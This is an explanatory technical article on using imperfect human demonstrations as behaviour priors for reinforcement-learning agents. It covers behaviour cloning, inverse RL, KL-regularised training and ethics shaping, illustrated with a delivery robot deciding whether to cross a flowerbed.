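# Guiding autonomous agents toward human preferences with imperfect human demonstrations

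## What does it mean to guide an agent by how people behave?

Guiding an agent by how people behave means using records of what people did as evidence about how a machine should act. In one form, engineers fit a statistical model to records of people's behaviour in some setting. For each situation, the model gives the probability that a person would take each available action. The engineers then train a machine to do its own task and penalise it for actions that, according to the model, a person would be unlikely to take. They hope the machine will respect things people care about even where nobody wrote them into the task.

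Guiding an agent by how people behave is useful because engineers usually specify a machine's job as a numerical score, and good scores are hard to write. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that designers struggle to turn their preferences into a mathematical function, and that a system optimising the function may exploit it in ways they never intended. People can easily show some of what they cannot write down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup.

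### Agents, rewards and demonstrations

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving feedback. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes this process as a loop. The agent, which makes the decisions, observes its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns a new state and a number called the reward, and the loop repeats. The reward function is the rule that assigns this number. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, so it fully describes the agent's behavior.

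The agent is trained to maximise its total reward over time. Engineers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the total from time t onward is r<sub>t+1</sub> + γr<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²r<sub>t+3</sub> + …. In Bista's example, a drone that relays phone signals gets the most immediate reward by hovering over a crowd, but when its battery is low, it gets more in the long run by leaving to recharge. The agent receives only a score, not the right answer, so it has to find out by trial which behaviour scores higher.

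A demonstration is a record of the situations a person met and the actions they took. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) represents a set of demonstrations as a list of pairs, (s<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>) to (s<sub>n</sub>, a<sub>n</sub>). People can provide demonstrations on purpose, by pushing a robot arm through a motion or steering it with a joystick, or without meaning to teach anything, when somebody observes them.

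Suppose people walk across a public park from the gate to a bus stop, and a flowerbed lies directly between the two. Most walk around the flowerbed, but occasionally someone cuts through it. A camera films them. A delivery robot must now cross the same park to reach a house on the far side. Its reward function counts only speed, and the fastest route runs through the flowerbed.

Here the state is a position in the park, an action is a step in some direction, and each filmed walk is a demonstration. The robot has a related task, with the same situations and actions as the walkers' but a different goal. Speed is a proxy reward, which captures only part of what people want.

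The designer could add a penalty for crushing flowers, but it wouldn't cover the picnic blanket or the wet cement that the designer didn't think of. Each added term also needs a weight, which can be hard to set. In Bista's drone example, the drones waste energy if service counts for too much, and they save their batteries and serve people badly if energy counts for too much. The walkers already step around picnic blankets without the designer having to specify a penalty.

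### Three uses of the same film

The simplest way to use the film is to train the robot to walk to the bus stop by copying the people in it. This is called behaviour cloning. Engineers use supervised learning to adjust a policy until it gives high probability to the actions people took in the states where they took them. This requires only the state–action pairs from the demonstrations, with no reward function and no practice in the park.

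A copy of that kind is of little use once the task changes. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must drive across a city as fast as possible. A cloned policy turns right at a certain junction because the expert did, and it can fail at a junction the expert never visited. Engineers can partly fix this by giving the policy the destination as an extra input, but they need demonstrations with many different end points, which a film of people all heading for one bus stop doesn't provide. Gammelli and colleagues expect a policy trained this way to cope better with goals that nobody demonstrated.

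Inverse reinforcement learning uses the person's actions to infer a reward function that they appear to be pursuing. In a common version, the engineer lists features that might matter, such as seconds spent and flowers crushed, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them: R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), where φ is the list of features and w the list of weights. An algorithm then alternates between adjusting the weights to explain the demonstrations better and finding the policy that would score best under those weights.

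Inferred preferences apply in more situations than copied behavior does. From the driver's routes, an algorithm might infer a preference for high speed limits and few stop signs, which is useful on streets the driver never saw. Inferring preferences can also help when the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's. The best route for a person on foot may be a poor one for a wheeled robot, but a preference against crushing flowers applies to both.

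This approach requires more of the engineer, who needs the right features, a way to find good policies for each candidate reward, and an assumption about how closely people's actions match what they want. Even then, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if all the weights are zero, every policy is equally good, so any behaviour fits. In the park, the walkers' reward also includes getting to the bus stop, and someone has to separate that from their regard for the flowers before the robot can use the reward.

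Both methods can start from demonstrations alone. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) contrasts them with a setting in which the agent can also act in the environment and collect reward. Engineers use the behaviour prior in this setting. They fit a policy to the demonstrations, often by plain behaviour cloning, and keep it as a reference, written π<sub>0</sub>, rather than letting it control the robot. They then train the robot on its task reward minus a penalty that grows as its policy departs from π<sub>0</sub>. *Skill Preferences* (2021), a paper on learning robot skills from human feedback, describes the general idea as biasing the agent toward the actions most likely under the demonstrations.

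At the edge of the flowerbed, π<sub>0</sub> assigns a high probability to turning aside. If the penalty for driving straight ahead outweighs the seconds saved, the robot also turns aside and continues to its own destination. Nobody has to tell the robot about flowers or explain why people avoid them. The method does need a task reward, some practice, a choice of penalty size, and demonstrations from situations like those the robot will meet.

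The drawback is that the prior includes everything the walkers tend to do. At the fork where they turn off for the bus stop, π<sub>0</sub> pulls the robot toward the bus stop too, and the penalty treats that turn the same as the turn around the flowers.

Some research uses behaviour priors to speed up learning. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, learn priors that capture patterns of movement and interaction common to a set of related tasks, so that agents can learn new tasks more efficiently. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* likewise measures how far demonstrations reduce the experience an agent needs. In work of this kind, the prior mostly favours behaviour that the reward also favours. For example, a walking robot earns its reward sooner if its prior already contains a gait. To spare the flowerbed, the prior must instead discourage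 behaviour that the reward favours, and faster learning is only weak evidence that it can.

### How demonstrations go wrong

Whatever is wrong with the film affects all of these methods. Sagheb and Losey separate what a person showed from what the person meant. They write the demonstrated action as a = a* + ε, where a* is the ideal action that the person had in mind and ε is an error. Nobody knows how the errors are distributed, and the distribution can differ from one state to the next. More broadly, an imperfect demonstration is one that departs from what the person would want done, for any of several reasons:

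- Random slips. Someone teaching a robot arm to play air hockey presses the wrong joystick button and misses the puck.
- Systematic bias. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Alice overvalues whatever is close at hand, and does not foresee it when planning the route.
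- False beliefs. In another of their examples, a person may be walking to a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed.
- Lack of skill. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, point to driving data from electric cars, which mixes drivers of widely varying ability without any label to tell them apart.
- Physical constraint. A robot with many joints is hard to steer from a distance, as Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, notes, so the record shows what the operator could manage. In the park, a parent keeps to the gravel because the pram's wheels sink in soil.
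- Different aims. Some people in the film are not going to the bus stop. One is exercising a dog, and another came to see the flowers and walks round the bed twice.

Random errors go in all directions, so the general pattern of behavior becomes clear with enough demonstrations. This doesn't work for systematic errors, or biases, because they recur and look more like part of the pattern as demonstrations accumulate. Yet much work on inferring rewards assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often and their errors are random. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how this assumption affects the inferred reward. They simulated people with known biases, including shortsightedness, excessive optimism, an illusion of control over chance events, and a stronger response to losses than to gains. Treating such a person as noisily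 rational could leave the robot with a worse estimate of the reward than it had before it observed anyone.

Methods built for imperfect demonstrations can have the same weakness. Pan and colleagues describe an earlier method that models poor behaviour as a uniformly random choice of action. Hardly any bad drivers act at random. They repeat the same mistakes every day, such as braking late or following too closely.

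Differences in people's aims get less attention than differences in their skill. Sagheb and Losey recommend their method for teachers who share a common intent. Pan and colleagues allow people's skill to vary, but in their model all demonstrators mix the same optimal behaviour with the same suboptimal behaviour, in different proportions. These assumptions are reasonable for people asked to show a robot one task, but they fit a crowd in a park rather badly.

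Engineers fit a behaviour prior to predict what people do, so it absorbs every kind of flaw on the list. *Skill Preferences* warns that noisy, suboptimal or irrelevant records can degrade whatever the agent learns afterwards. *Physical AI* cautions that even a policy that closely matches recorded actions can fail when it has to carry out the whole task.

### What people do and what they want

Even a flawless recording of a person's movements leaves out the reason for them. It shows a revealed choice, which is the option the person took out of those that were open. A preference is what the person would want done on reflection. Suppose three people walk around a flower bed. The first does it for the sake of the flowers and is acting on a preference. The second does it out of habit, because she took the gravel path every morning before the gardeners dug the bed and has not thought about it since.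 The third would happily cut through but expects the people on the benches to disapprove. He is following a social norm, a pattern that people keep to partly because others expect it of them.

All of these walkers take the same path in the summer film, but they might behave differently in winter, when the bed is bare soil. The flower lover could then cut across it, the habitual walker would still go round, and the man who goes round because of the benches would perhaps check whether anyone was sitting there. A prior fitted to the summer film captures the turn but not the reason for it.

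Norms are a difficult case because a norm often protects someone else's preference. The man's restraint goes against his own inclination and serves the gardener. A robot that copied his restraint would also serve the gardener, and most people would probably approve, but it would not be following the preference of the man it learned from.

A person's choices can also differ from their own preferences. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model could predict that person's behaviour very well and still miss what they value. Counting choices does not reliably reveal preferences either. In one of their examples, a simulated diner picks the donut shop on two outings out of three. A model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the vegetarian café, while a model that does not allow for it infers that the diner prefers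 donuts.

It is hard to check which of two such models is right about a real person. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because nobody has direct access to a human's reward function, and biases may also distort people's answers if experimenters ask for it. Evans and colleagues instead asked 120 people to explain walks like Alice's, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. The model's inferences therefore resemble those of onlookers, which makes them plausible, though onlookers can be wrong about a stranger.

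### Two ways to lose the flowerbed

Whether a behaviour prior protects the flowers depends on two separate things. The first is whether the prior contains the preference, meaning that π<sub>0</sub> gives low probability to the actions people would object to in the places where the robot will be. The second is whether the prior still influences what the robot does when the reward favours those actions.

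A prior can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose every walker goes around the flower bed because they love the flowers, and the film shows this clearly. If the delivery company sets a high enough reward for each second saved, the robot still scores best by taking the penalty and driving through the bed. Suppose instead that the penalty is so large that the robot hardly ever departs from what the walkers did. If they went around only because of a fence that is no longer there, the robot will make a pointless detour every day. If they mostly cut through the bed, the robot will do the same and trample the flowers.

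The remedies also differ. Better demonstrations improve the prior, but a large reward can still outweigh it. A heavier penalty makes the robot follow the prior more closely, including the walkers' slips and biases as well as their care for the flowers.

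## How does a behaviour prior steer an agent on a different task?

A behaviour prior steers an agent by penalising unusual actions. The penalty depends on how far the agent's policy has moved from the prior π<sub>0</sub>, which stays frozen during training, and on a weight, β. This weight sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify a given departure.

### Fitting, freezing and training

Engineers usually fit the prior by behaviour cloning with maximum likelihood, minimising −Σ log π<sub>0</sub>(a<sub>i</sub> | s<sub>i</sub>) over all recorded state-action pairs. If 50 of the 1,000 people who reach the edge of the flowerbed walk through it, the best-fitting probability of crossing there is 5%.

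The same method works on very large datasets. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a prior on about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing Minecraft. The videos did not show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers first trained a separate model to infer each action from the frames before and after it. They trained this model on 1,962 hours of play with recorded keypresses, and its keypress accuracy was 90.6%.

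A frozen prior gives the agent a fixed reference. Many reinforcement learning algorithms instead penalise divergence from a recent copy of the agent, to stop any one update from changing it too much. Tirumala and colleagues point out that this moving reference does not necessarily constrain the final policy. For example, a robot could go a little further into the flowerbed at every update while staying close to its previous version.

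The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In a state s it is

KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>) = Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π<sub>0</sub>(a | s)],

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies agree in that state and positive otherwise. Training then maximises the expected value of

Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> [r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) − β KL(π(· | s<sub>t</sub>) ‖ π<sub>0</sub>(· | s<sub>t</sub>))].

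In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the agent is penalised for diverging from the prior. A designer can choose the penalty weight, β, directly or choose how much divergence to allow. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020) did the latter in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*. Their algorithm adjusts β during training to hold the divergence near a target. With either method, the prior must keep some uncertainty. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports that a nearly certain prior can make the penalty explode and training unstable.

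### The policy that training aims for

For a single decision, the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(a) = π<sub>0</sub>(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π<sub>0</sub>(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all the actions, so that the probabilities add up to one. The agent starts from the prior's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward.

The proof takes two lines. Rearranging the formula gives r(a) = β log [Z π*(a)/π<sub>0</sub>(a)]. Putting this into the objective, expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>), cancels π<sub>0</sub> and leaves

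β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same whatever the agent does. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. Maximising the penalised reward therefore means bringing π as close as possible to π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this identity for the training of language models.

When actions have later consequences, the action's total value Q(s, a) replaces the reward. This value is the immediate reward plus the rewards the agent can expect later, minus later penalties. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this version in an imitation learning algorithm whose reference policy may itself come from behaviour cloning. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, computing V(s) = β log Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>0</sub>(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) at each state, and the policy is π<sub>0</sub>(a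 | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

Because the value includes future penalties, the agent may change course early to avoid a place where its task would force it to act strangely.

### The park in numbers

Suppose the delivery robot can reach its house in 4 steps through the flowerbed or in 8 steps around it, and its reward is −1 per step. In the film, 5% of people cross the flowerbed and 95% go around it.

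The prior gives a low probability to entering the bed. It gives a high probability to continuing across, because people who step in nearly always carry on to the other side. Almost the whole penalty therefore falls on the first step into the bed, so it is fair to treat this as one choice between two routes.

Crossing has a reward of −4 and going round a reward of −8, so the formula gives

odds of crossing = (0.05/0.95) × exp(4/β).

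The robot crosses with probability 12.5% at β = 4, 28% at β = 2, and 74% at β = 1. It is equally likely to cross or not when exp(4/β) = 19, which happens near β = 1.36. The flowers and the film are the same in every case. A designer can turn a mostly careful robot into a mostly careless one just by valuing time somewhat more or writing the reward in different units. Doubling every reward, for example, has the same effect as halving β.

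However large β is, the robot never crosses less often than people do. A very large β brings its rate down to theirs, 5%, and any reward for speed raises it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that if the prior gives every action some probability, the best policy does too. The paper presents this as a benefit because it keeps a model's outputs varied. It is a drawback when the aim is to rule out an action, because a few careless walkers in the film are enough to keep the probability of trampling above zero.

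The prior records how rare an act is, not how bad it is. Suppose that another 4-step route runs behind the bandstand and is harmless, but so muddy that only 5% of people take it. Given the same 8-step alternative, the robot takes this route exactly as often as it would take the route through the flowers. If half the walkers cut across a newly seeded lawn to save 4 steps, the robot at β = 4 crosses the lawn 73% of the time, even if this does more damage than walking through the flowers.

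Making an act rarer also raises its penalty only slowly, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of rarity. If an act becomes ten times rarer among people, the reward needed to make the robot indifferent rises by only about 2.3β. At β = 1, saving two or three more steps offsets that increase. By contrast, a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best-scoring share of what the prior would do, can make an act at most a fixed number of times more likely than it is under the prior.

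### Reading the formula as Bayesian updating

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis accounts for the evidence and then rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayesian inference. They study language models, where π<sub>0</sub> is the model before fine-tuning and the reward scores its text, but the algebra is the same.

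They define an event, "this output is optimal", and set its probability to exp(r) for an output with reward r, which is a valid probability as long as rewards are never positive. Conditioning the prior π<sub>0</sub> on this event with Bayes' rule gives π<sub>0</sub>(x) exp(r(x))/Z, which is the best policy at β = 1. Other values of β just rescale the reward.

For the park, this amounts to filtering the filmed walks. If 500 of 10,000 walks cross the bed, then at β = 4 the filter keeps each crossing with probability exp(−1), about 37%, and each walk round the bed with probability exp(−2), about 14%. Roughly 184 crossings and 1,286 walks round remain, so crossings make up 12.5% of the total, matching the earlier figure. A fully trained robot chooses its route as if drawing at random from these remaining walks. A smaller β makes the filter stricter, but no value of β can add a walk that was never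 filmed.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that the same correspondence holds for whole sequences of actions. The correspondence is mainly useful for diagnosing failures. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing the target π* from training a policy to match it, and either step can go wrong on its own. If a robot tramples the flowers, the designer can ask whether π* already included the trampling, in which case more training will not help, or whether π* was good and the training fell short of it.

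The Bayesian language can also mislead, because the "evidence" here is the reward function rather than an observation of the world, and the update treats it as true. When the reward is a proxy that leaves out flowers, the robot updates toward shorter trips as if they were certainly better. Korbak and colleagues say that their account gives limited guidance on practical choices such as training settings. One of these settings is β, and the robot crossed 12.5% or 74% of the time depending on its value.

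### The order of the two policies

The KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments. The penalty used so far, KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>), is called the reverse order, and KL(π<sub>0</sub> ‖ π) is called the forward order. As *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, the reverse order penalises an agent for often doing what the reference rarely does, while the forward order penalises it for rarely doing what the reference often does.

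Nobody in the film walks over the picnic blanket. Suppose the robot drives over it half the time and otherwise behaves as people do. If the prior gives that action a probability of exactly zero, the reverse divergence is infinite. The forward divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69, because the robot does everything else half as often as people do. If the robot instead behaves as people do but never crosses the flowerbed, the reverse divergence is only about 0.05. The forward divergence is infinite, because 5% of people cross the flowerbed and the robot never does. A forward penalty would therefore force the robot to cross it occasionally.

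Fitted priors usually give every action some small probability, so in practice the infinities become large finite numbers, but the contrast between the two orders remains. The reverse order is the natural choice for keeping an agent away from things people avoid.

The best policies differ as well. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives both. Under the forward order, the best probability of an action is βπ<sub>0</sub>(a)/(λ − r(a)), where λ is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The park then gives these chances of crossing the flowerbed:

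| β | Reverse order, KL(π ‖ π<sub>0</sub>) | Forward order, KL(π<sub>0</sub> ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 22% |
| 2 | 28% | 55% |
| 1 | 74% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 88% |

With a strong penalty, the reverse order restrains the robot better than the forward order does. With a weak penalty, the reverse order barely restrains it, because the reward enters through an exponential. Under the forward order, the robot still goes round the bed about one time in eight.

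Experiments do not settle which order works better, partly because the reference plays different roles. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the reverse order better for training a small language model on mathematical reasoning, probably because the forward order kept the model's choices more random than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found the forward order much better when the reference was a rough heuristic that the model had no reason to match closely. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) swapped the order in a simulated four-legged walker and found no significant difference. All three compared task success, but none counted actions that people would object to. The table suggests that the order could matter a good deal for how often an agent takes such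 actions.

Maximum-likelihood fitting uses the forward order. It penalises the prior for giving a low probability to anything in the record, so a well-fitted π<sub>0</sub> spreads probability over everything people did, including their mistakes. The agent's training then uses the reverse order, which lets the agent specialise within that range.

### Hiding the destination from the prior

Plain cloning from the park film produces a prior that pulls the robot towards the bus stop. The usual remedy is to withhold some information from the prior, π<sub>0</sub>. The agent's policy receives everything, including its own destination, but π<sub>0</sub> receives only part, such as the state of the robot's body and the ground just ahead, so it can learn only habits that depend on those inputs alone.

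Tirumala and colleagues show that, for a set of tasks that differ only in their goals, the ideal prior is the average of the best policies for each task, weighted by how likely each task is given what has happened so far. For example, the film might show three equally large groups of people who split up at a fork to reach the bus stop, the playground and the café. A prior that isn't given the destination assigns each branch a probability of one third, so a robot that always takes its own branch incurs a penalty of β log 3, about 1.1β. If all three groups go round the flowerbed 95% of the time, a robot that always crosses it incurs a penalty of β log 20, about 3.0β. The penalty for crossing the flowerbed is larger because averaging dilutes habits that belong to one goal but keeps those that all the groups share.

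Removing the goal from the prior's input only works if the goals in the demonstrations vary. If everyone in a film is walking to the bus stop, the prior will still learn to head there. A prior with memory can also recover a hidden goal, because it can often infer where a person is heading from the last twenty steps of their walk.

Galashov and colleagues tested the idea on simulated bodies that had to walk to targets, push boxes and gather apples in a maze. They trained the prior, which they call a default policy, alongside the agent. A prior with access to all the agent's information could copy the agent, and the penalty would do little to carry habits from one situation to another. Withholding information about the task forces the prior to learn more general behaviour. A prior that received only joint angles and similar readings from the body learned the movements of walking. In one run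 with the four-legged walker, the divergence between agent and prior stayed low between targets and rose sharply near each one, where the body had to stop and turn.

The prior sped up learning considerably when the body was complex and the reward came only on success. With simple bodies, or with a reward that gave constant feedback, it had little or no effect. In a separate set of 30 first-person tasks with 648 possible actions, even a default policy with no input helped. It learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%, which is a better guess than choosing uniformly.

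They also reused trained priors on a harder task, in which the walker had to push a box to one target and then go to another. A prior from a box-pushing task helped more than one from a walking task, and it helped most when its input included the box's position. Tirumala and colleagues found the same pattern, but warn that a prior with information about the box would be the wrong one to use if touching the box reduced the reward in the new task.

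The inputs the designer keeps for the prior matter as much as the ones removed. A prior that receives only the robot's wheel positions cannot learn to avoid flowers, because it cannot tell a flowerbed from gravel. One that receives exact map coordinates may learn to avoid a particular flowerbed without learning to avoid others. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which features of the scene people's preferences depend on. This is less work than writing a penalty for each feature, but it brings back some of the difficulty of writing a reward function.

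The experiments are good evidence that goal-independent habits transfer. But the priors in both studies came from the agents' own solutions to earlier tasks, not from people, and the results are again about how fast agents learn.

### Starting from the clone, and choosing among skills

A simpler way to use demonstrations is to start training from the cloned policy and then reward the agent for its task alone. At first, the robot crosses the flowerbed 5% of the time. But the objective does not include π<sub>0</sub>, and the policy with the highest reward crosses every time. The demonstrations affect where training starts, and how often the robot still avoids the flowerbed depends on how long training runs.

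Pertsch and colleagues compared the two arrangements on simulated tasks. Without the penalty, a policy that started from the prior quickly moved away from it and learned much more slowly. With the penalty and a random start, the agent could still learn the tasks, but training was slower and less stable and needed extra exploration drawn from the prior. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the weakness of a cloned start, because their standard algorithm also rewards randomness, which pushes a policy away from its initial behaviour.

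Results from language models are less favourable to the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with starting from the original model and stopping once the divergence reaches a threshold. In the experiments it cites, the penalty produced more proxy reward at a given divergence but no more true reward. Starting from a cloned policy and applying a strict stopping rule may therefore provide much of the same benefit. However, this approach has no fixed policy to settle on, so further training undoes the benefit.

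Another approach builds the prior into the agent's controls. *Parrot* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trains a function that turns random numbers into actions, so that most random numbers produce actions that were common in the record. The agent then learns to choose the numbers. Even before this learning, a robot arm using Parrot reaches for objects, while an ordinary untrained arm moves aimlessly. The Parrot arm also outperformed one that started from a clone, which made progress on only two of the tasks.

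Singh and colleagues made the function reversible so that every action still has some number that produces it, and the agent can try things the record did not contain. In the park, about 5% of the random numbers would lead through the flowerbed. A robot that found one of these numbers could use it every time without penalty. Parrot affects what an agent tries first but leaves the best policy unchanged, so it does not protect the flowers in the long run.

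Pertsch and colleagues keep the KL penalty but apply it to the agent's choice of skills, which are short sequences of actions, instead of single actions. Their method, SPiRL, cuts the demonstrations into skills and compresses them into a space of a few dimensions, where similar skills are close together. A skill prior gives the probability of each skill in the current state. The agent picks a skill, carries it out for a fixed number of steps, and picks again.

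Longer units make exploration more coherent. An agent that samples one likely action at a time tends to wander, whereas a sampled skill might take it through a doorway. In a simulated maze four times the size of those in the training data, SPiRL was the only method tested that reached the goal. Another test used a simulated kitchen, with training data from 400 sequences of people steering a robot arm. In one comparison there, the SPiRL agent completed all four parts of a new task, while an agent with a prior over single actions completed two and one with skills but no prior completed one. A single skill prior also worked for three different goals in the maze, with success rates near 100%.

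SPiRL tolerated poor data to a degree. In a block-stacking task, the robot stacked an average of 3.5 blocks after training on good data, 2.0 when half the data consisted of random actions, and 1.0 when three quarters did. Random actions are an easy flaw for a prior to handle, though, because they seldom resemble a skill. If many people shared a bad habit, SPiRL would learn it as a skill.

*Skill-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Acceleration from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2024) describes one later variation on this design, ASPiRe, which learns separate skill priors from different datasets and adjusts the weight of each to suit the task. In principle, a designer could use it to learn separate priors for getting around obstacles and for catching buses. Singh and colleagues and Pertsch and colleagues both suggest that their priors could also make exploration safer, but leave that to future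 work.

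## Can a behaviour prior carry norms that the task reward leaves out?

A behaviour prior can carry norms that the task reward leaves out, at least in small simulations, if the demonstrations contain them. Wu and Lin (2018) tested this most directly in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They counted how often an agent hurt or helped bystanders whom its reward ignored, rather than measuring how fast it learned.

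They worry about rewards that cover only the task. An agent that has to fetch medicine might rob the pharmacy, and one that has to travel quickly might pass an injured person without helping. Even a hand-written rule for such a case can go out of date, because what people find acceptable changes with the circumstances.

Wu and Lin assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal it serves. If so, the designer of a shopping robot doesn't need recordings of people doing the robot's job and could instead use recordings of people wandering around any commercial district, which are much easier to collect. Wu and Lin limit the claim to norms that do not depend on the agent's goal, such as helping injured people or not hitting animals while driving.

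### Penalties for rare acts and bonuses for common ones

Their method, ethics shaping, adds an extra reward to the task reward after each action. Its size is the KL divergence of the agent's policy from the human policy in that state, multiplied by a weight. Whether it is a penalty or a bonus depends on how often people choose the action:

- The agent gets a penalty if people almost never choose the action and the agent chooses it more often than they do. Cutting into a queue is an example.
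- The agent gets a bonus if people almost always choose the action and the agent chooses it less often than they do. An example is stopping for someone who is badly hurt.
- In all other cases the agent gets nothing extra.

The designer sets the thresholds for "almost never" and "almost always", and a separate weight for penalties and for bonuses.

Suppose the thresholds are 10% and 90%, both weights are 1, and the delivery robot always drives through the flowerbed that 95% of people avoid. The divergence is log 20, about 3.0, so crossing lowers the robot's reward by 3.0 and going round raises it by 3.0. That difference of 6 outweighs the four steps the robot saves by crossing. But the divergence shrinks as the robot improves. Once it crosses only half the time, the difference is about 1.7, and crossing again gives the higher reward. The weights therefore matter as much as β did, and Wu and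 Lin report results for the best settings they found.

Ethics shaping has one clear advantage over a plain KL penalty. At the three-way fork, the plain penalty reduces the robot's reward for always taking the same branch. Ethics shaping leaves the reward unchanged whichever branch the robot takes, because a probability of one third lies between the thresholds.

The way Wu and Lin estimate the human policy may undo this advantage. They treat each recorded action as a 95% reliable vote for the single best action in that state. Under their formula, the odds of action a over action b are 19 to the power n<sub>a</sub> − n<sub>b</sub>, where n<sub>a</sub> and n<sub>b</sub> are the number of times people took each action. If 12 people go left and 10 go right, the odds for left are 19², or 361 to 1, as if people almost never went right. Unless the designer scales the counts down first, the formula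 turns slight majorities into near certainties, which makes it a poor fit for states with more than one right action.

### Babies, cats and people trapped in traffic

In the first experiment, a robot starts in one corner of a 10 by 10 grid and has to fetch milk from the opposite corner. It gets a reward of 20 for reaching the milk and loses 1 for every other step. The grid also holds 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square soothes the baby, and moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it, but neither affects the reward. The 48,620 shortest routes, each 18 steps long, therefore all earn the same reward, regardless of how many babies the robot hurts.

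With ethics shaping, the robot crossed fewer quiet babies and soothed more crying ones than it did with the same learning algorithm alone, and it learned to reach the milk about as quickly.

The robot also soothed more babies than its demonstrators had. A demonstrator soothed a crying baby only when the baby happened to be on a neighbouring square. The robot learns the long-run value of each move, so a bonus for soothing a baby also raises the value of the moves that lead to the baby, and the robot can plan a route past several babies. A mistaken bonus derived from the data would also raise the value of the moves that lead to it.

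Two features make this task easy. First, many routes are equally short, so the norms often only have to break a tie. Second, the robot's state is just its position, so the human policy records which squares to avoid but doesn't link them to babies, and it would be useless if somebody moved the babies.

The two driving tasks are harder because the norm can conflict with the reward. The agent drives faster than all other cars and can go straight or change lanes. It loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight. In the first task, injured cats lie in some lanes. Ethics shaping significantly reduced the number of cats hit, with no significant difference in total reward or collisions. In the second task, elderly people with dementia are trapped in traffic, and the car rescues them by driving through their position. Ethics shaping produced many more rescues. Collisions hardly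 changed, but total reward fell slightly because the car had to change lanes to reach people.

The scene is much the same in both tasks, but the car learned to steer away from cats in the first and towards people in the second, so the difference must have come from the demonstrations. The car's priorities also came from the demonstrations. In the first task, the demonstrators put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding other cars, and few passengers would choose that order.

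All of these demonstrations were synthetic. In the milk task, the "human" data were random walks that Wu and Lin programmed to avoid quiet babies and soothe adjacent crying ones, each with probability 0.95. For the driving tasks, they constructed trajectories that followed similar rules, with some randomness added. The experiments therefore show that an agent can recover a norm that somebody has put into the data. They don't test whether ordinary human records contain such norms. Testing that requires data from real people, such as the driver records used in later work.

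### Rare acts and wrong acts

Random walks also hide a weakness in the assumption that rare actions are wrong. A random walker has no goal, so it tries all permitted directions about equally often, and the only moves it rarely makes are those the rules forbid. People with goals leave most available actions untried, even though few of those actions are wrong.

Suppose 1% of the people who pass a house are delivering parcels, and all of them, and nobody else, step over a low chain to reach the door. Suppose also that 1% of the people who reach the flowerbed trample it, whatever their errand. Both acts have a frequency of 1%, so ethics shaping penalises a delivery robot for both, although its job requires it to cross the chain. Only sorting the records by errand reveals the difference, because 100% of the people with parcels cross the chain, while 1% of them trample the flowers.

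Ethics shaping can also penalise good acts when they are rare. If only 3% of passers-by stop for a man who has fallen, helping him is below the threshold, and the robot gets a penalty for helping more often than people do. Ethics shaping also does not penalise common harmful acts, such as cutting across the newly seeded lawn.

Wu and Lin recognise part of the problem and require data from people with diverse goals. This helps when many of those people have errands that require the act in question, but not when the robot's errand is rare or missing from the data, or when most people behave badly.

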